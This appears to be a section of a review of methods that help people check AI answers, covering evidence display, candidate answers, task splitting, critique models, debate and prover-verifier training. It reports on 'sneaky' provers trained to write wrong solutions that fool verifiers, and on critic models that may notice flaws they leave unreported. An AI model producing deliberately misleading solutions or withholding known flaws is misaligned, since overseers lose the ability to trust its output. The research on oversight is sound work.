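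Documents can contain something that the answer left out or got wrong, which an argument written to support the answer is unlikely to include. But they only help if people are willing to take the time to read them. Warren and colleagues compare their design with an earlier study in which people had to follow links to sources and did so only 22–28% of the time. In the Warren study, the documents opened in the same window, and 64% of participants read both documents for every claim. For the bank, this suggests showing the bank statement next to the missed payment on the officer's screen, rather than in another system.

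In pilot sessions, people had no time limit and only had to decide whether each claim was true. The documents were so useful that people often read them and ignored the AI. This nearly spoiled the experiment, so the researchers changed the question and gave people at most five minutes per claim. When the evidence is short and decisive, a reader may not need a recommendation.

Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, and some trusted documents because they contained statistics.

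### Two candidate answers, or several smaller questions

Showing a second possible answer could warn people that the first might be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model gave its two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation, and participants then chose their own answer. People were right 28.4% of the time when working alone and 38.3% of the time when shown the two answers. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time, so people shown its answers did better than it by less than one question out of the 122 tested.

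Most of the improvement came from people copying right answers. When the model's own answer was right, seeing two candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). When the model's answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). Participants tended to settle on the first candidate and discount the second, even when the second was right, much as the radiologists did with lists of five diagnoses. A second candidate gives readers new information but no way to choose between the two, and they seem to treat the order as a recommendation.

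In the same study, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tried splitting each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. GPT-5-mini answered all of them and sent a person the ones where its confidence was below 80%, about one in five. It then combined the answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants could see the model's proposed answers, which makes it harder to say why the method helped or failed.

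The results varied widely. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and by 10 on questions that required a web search. It did not change on three tests of detecting deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on only about 15 questions, because the 122 questions were spread over eight datasets, so the individual figures are much less reliable than the broad pattern.

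Splitting the task failed on deception because GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question participants had to answer, which was whether an AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, participants received questions about gardening and none about the AI's behaviour. Splitting a task makes each check smaller, but the model determines what gets checked and may leave out a part it fails to identify as a problem. For the loan, the officer could be asked to confirm the card balance and the job tenure but not to check why the payment failed.

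Giving people only the subtasks where the model is unsure adds another risk, because they never see the ones where it is confident and wrong. On the deception tests, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

### Critiques, debates and solutions written for a checker

Language models have also brought back the critic of the 1990s, though it now usually comments on another model's work. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who read these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that human writers had planted to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out, so a critique with no serious objection doesn't prove that a summary is sound.

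Computer code is a harder test because a program can look right and still fail. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic model at OpenAI that caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

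Explanations designed to expose errors give people a specific place to look, as the notes on false claims did for the automated judges they helped in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. But people also spend time on false alarms. Someone who can run the code or reread the original text can dismiss a false alarm quickly, while a loan officer who receives a vague warning about "income stability" has no quick way to check it.

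In a debate, two debaters defend different answers and a judge, who knows less than they do, picks one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with human debaters who had read a story that the judge could not see. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

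Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved from reading comprehension to subjects on which people already have strong opinions, such as COVID-19. Judges again did better with two opposing advisers than with one, by up to about 10%.

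These results are more encouraging than those for two-sided arguments in the exam experiment, and the quotations are a likely reason. A debater defending the right answer can show the judge a sentence that the other side has to explain away, and the judge knows this new evidence is genuine. The exam participants saw only one model's arguments and had nothing outside the text to test them against.

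Debate also has an advantage in these experiments that it might not have at work, because one debater always defends the right answer. If both debaters had only the credit model's data, neither could quote the bank statement. Someone must also read the whole exchange, so debate probably suits a few difficult cases better than hundreds of routine ones.

Another approach changes how a model writes its solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) trained a strong model, the prover, on school mathematics while a weaker model, the verifier, judged its work. Training rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Learning from these wrong solutions made the verifier better at spotting errors.

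People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The first result suggests that a solution a weak model can follow is also easier for a person to follow. The second shows that the same training can produce errors that are unusually hard to see. A model trained this way also solves fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. The method needs many problems with known answers, which are available for arithmetic but rarely for loan decisions.

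### Stating what would have changed the decision

A simpler design has the system state what would have changed each decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes this for AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, while a person supervises. Each recorded choice would list the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the level of confidence, and a "falsifier", a condition that would overturn the choice. For example, if an agent resolves a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, it could add that the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a claim the supervisor can check.

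Lumbroso acknowledges that a system can invent such a condition, but points out that the supervisor can still test it and find it false, which isn't possible when a decision comes without a condition. The supervisor also needs enough knowledge to run the test. When Lumbroso delegated a whole mobile application to AI systems, he could check whether the application did what he wanted, but he could only read and question the reasons for its technical design.

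The paper gives a few examples from Lumbroso's own work but no controlled trial, so nobody knows whether stated conditions help people catch more errors. The bank's checking explanation ends with such a condition, a sentence on what follows if an entry is wrong. A bank could test the sentence's effect fairly easily by giving all its officers the same files, some with false entries planted in them, and showing the sentence to only half of the officers.
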